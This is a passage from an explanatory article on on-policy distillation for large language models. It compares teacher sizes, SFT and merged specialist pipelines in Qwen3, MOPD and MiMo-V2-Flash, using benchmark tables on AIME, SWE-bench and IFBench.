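On-policy distillation also depends on closeness, though here the distance is between two models instead of a model and a text. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and used reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They then distilled all three into the original fine-tuned model, sending each problem to the relevant specialist. In one test, they replaced the mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B:

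| Mathematics teacher | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | 45.4 | 54.5 |
| Specialist trained from the student | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, matching its 64 likeliest tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The stronger teacher made the student no better, and one version of the method destroyed its mathematical ability. The average reverse KL per token between student and teacher started at about 0.19 with the large model as teacher and 0.04 with the specialist. At the larger gap, the student receives mostly negative feedback, which steers it away from some outputs but gives it few good alternatives to strengthen.

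Larger teachers can still work, as the Qwen3 results show. The results probably differ because Qwen's students had first been trained on their teachers' outputs, whereas Ma, Wei and colleagues took most of their mathematics traces from a public dataset. But Thinking Machines found that Qwen3-8B taught its 8-billion-parameter student slightly better than Qwen3-32B did.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, Δ-MOPD. It calculates how training changed the teacher's scores for each token, then adds those changes to the student's original scores to create a target. The student therefore learns what the teacher gained from training without having to adopt the rest of its style.

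Training can still be unstable. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training on knights-and-knaves puzzles and never reached the teacher's level. The paper's variant surpassed the teacher. On AIME 2024, it took Qwen3-1.7B from 10% to above 41% in 150 updates, compared with about 25% for GRPO.

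The gap between SFT and on-policy distillation is smaller when both use the same suitable teachers. Ma, Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned their student directly on the specialists' responses. This student averaged 57.5% over the two AIME tests, compared with 58.4% for on-policy distillation, and did better on one of the two instruction-following tests. On-policy distillation had its clearest lead on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, where it scored 50.4% against 45.8%. These tasks can involve dozens of actions, so the student has more chances to reach situations its teacher would not. For a single mathematics problem, SFT on traces from a closely related teacher may work nearly as well as on-policy distillation.

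### What open-weight developers do

Open-weight developers now often combine copied traces, self-generated traces, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation in one pipeline, usually starting with copied traces. Lambert estimates that typical SFT datasets contain around a million prompts, and says that finding good prompts is often harder than getting responses to them. The Qwen team used QwQ-32B's traces for the cold start of its largest Qwen3 models, after removing those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork.

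Developers can use a model's own traces after reinforcement learning. The Qwen team trained the cold-started model with reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems, which raised its largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. The team then needed another round of SFT to teach the model to answer with or without long reasoning. To avoid damaging what the model had learned, the team generated the long traces for this round by rejection sampling from the model itself. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more general tasks.

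Smaller Qwen3 models skip most of this. They train on their teachers' outputs and then go through on-policy distillation, which takes about a tenth of the chip-hours of the full process. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for small models that handle images, followed by a reinforcement learning stage.

In 2026, several developers adopted on-policy distillation for their largest models too, using it to merge specialists. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes five coding specialists that each go through SFT and reinforcement learning before on-policy distillation combines them. *Motif 3* (2026) distils seven specialists into a student that starts from a general SFT model. The final stage uses only the specialists' token scores, with no reward for correct answers. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's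 technical report, describes nine specialists divided by subject and level of reasoning effort. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as other models that use the method.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, shows how well such a merger can work. Ma, Wei and colleagues report these scores:

| Test | Student before | Specialist | Student after |
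|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |

The merged model roughly matches each specialist in that specialist's field and beats the mathematics specialist on both mathematics tests. Training the specialists separately also lets teams work in parallel and restart one failed run without repeating the others.

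The teachers in this last stage are usually the developer's own models, which are close to the student and give the developer access to their token probabilities. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token the student writes, and closed models seldom provide this. Outside models therefore contribute mainly through the traces copied at the start, while much of the later improvement comes from training the specialists with reinforcement learning.

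Some developers add more reinforcement learning at the end. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (November 2026), a recipe for a 9-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, follows multi-teacher distillation with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. It cites evidence from text models that on-policy distillation gives later reinforcement learning a stronger start than SFT does.
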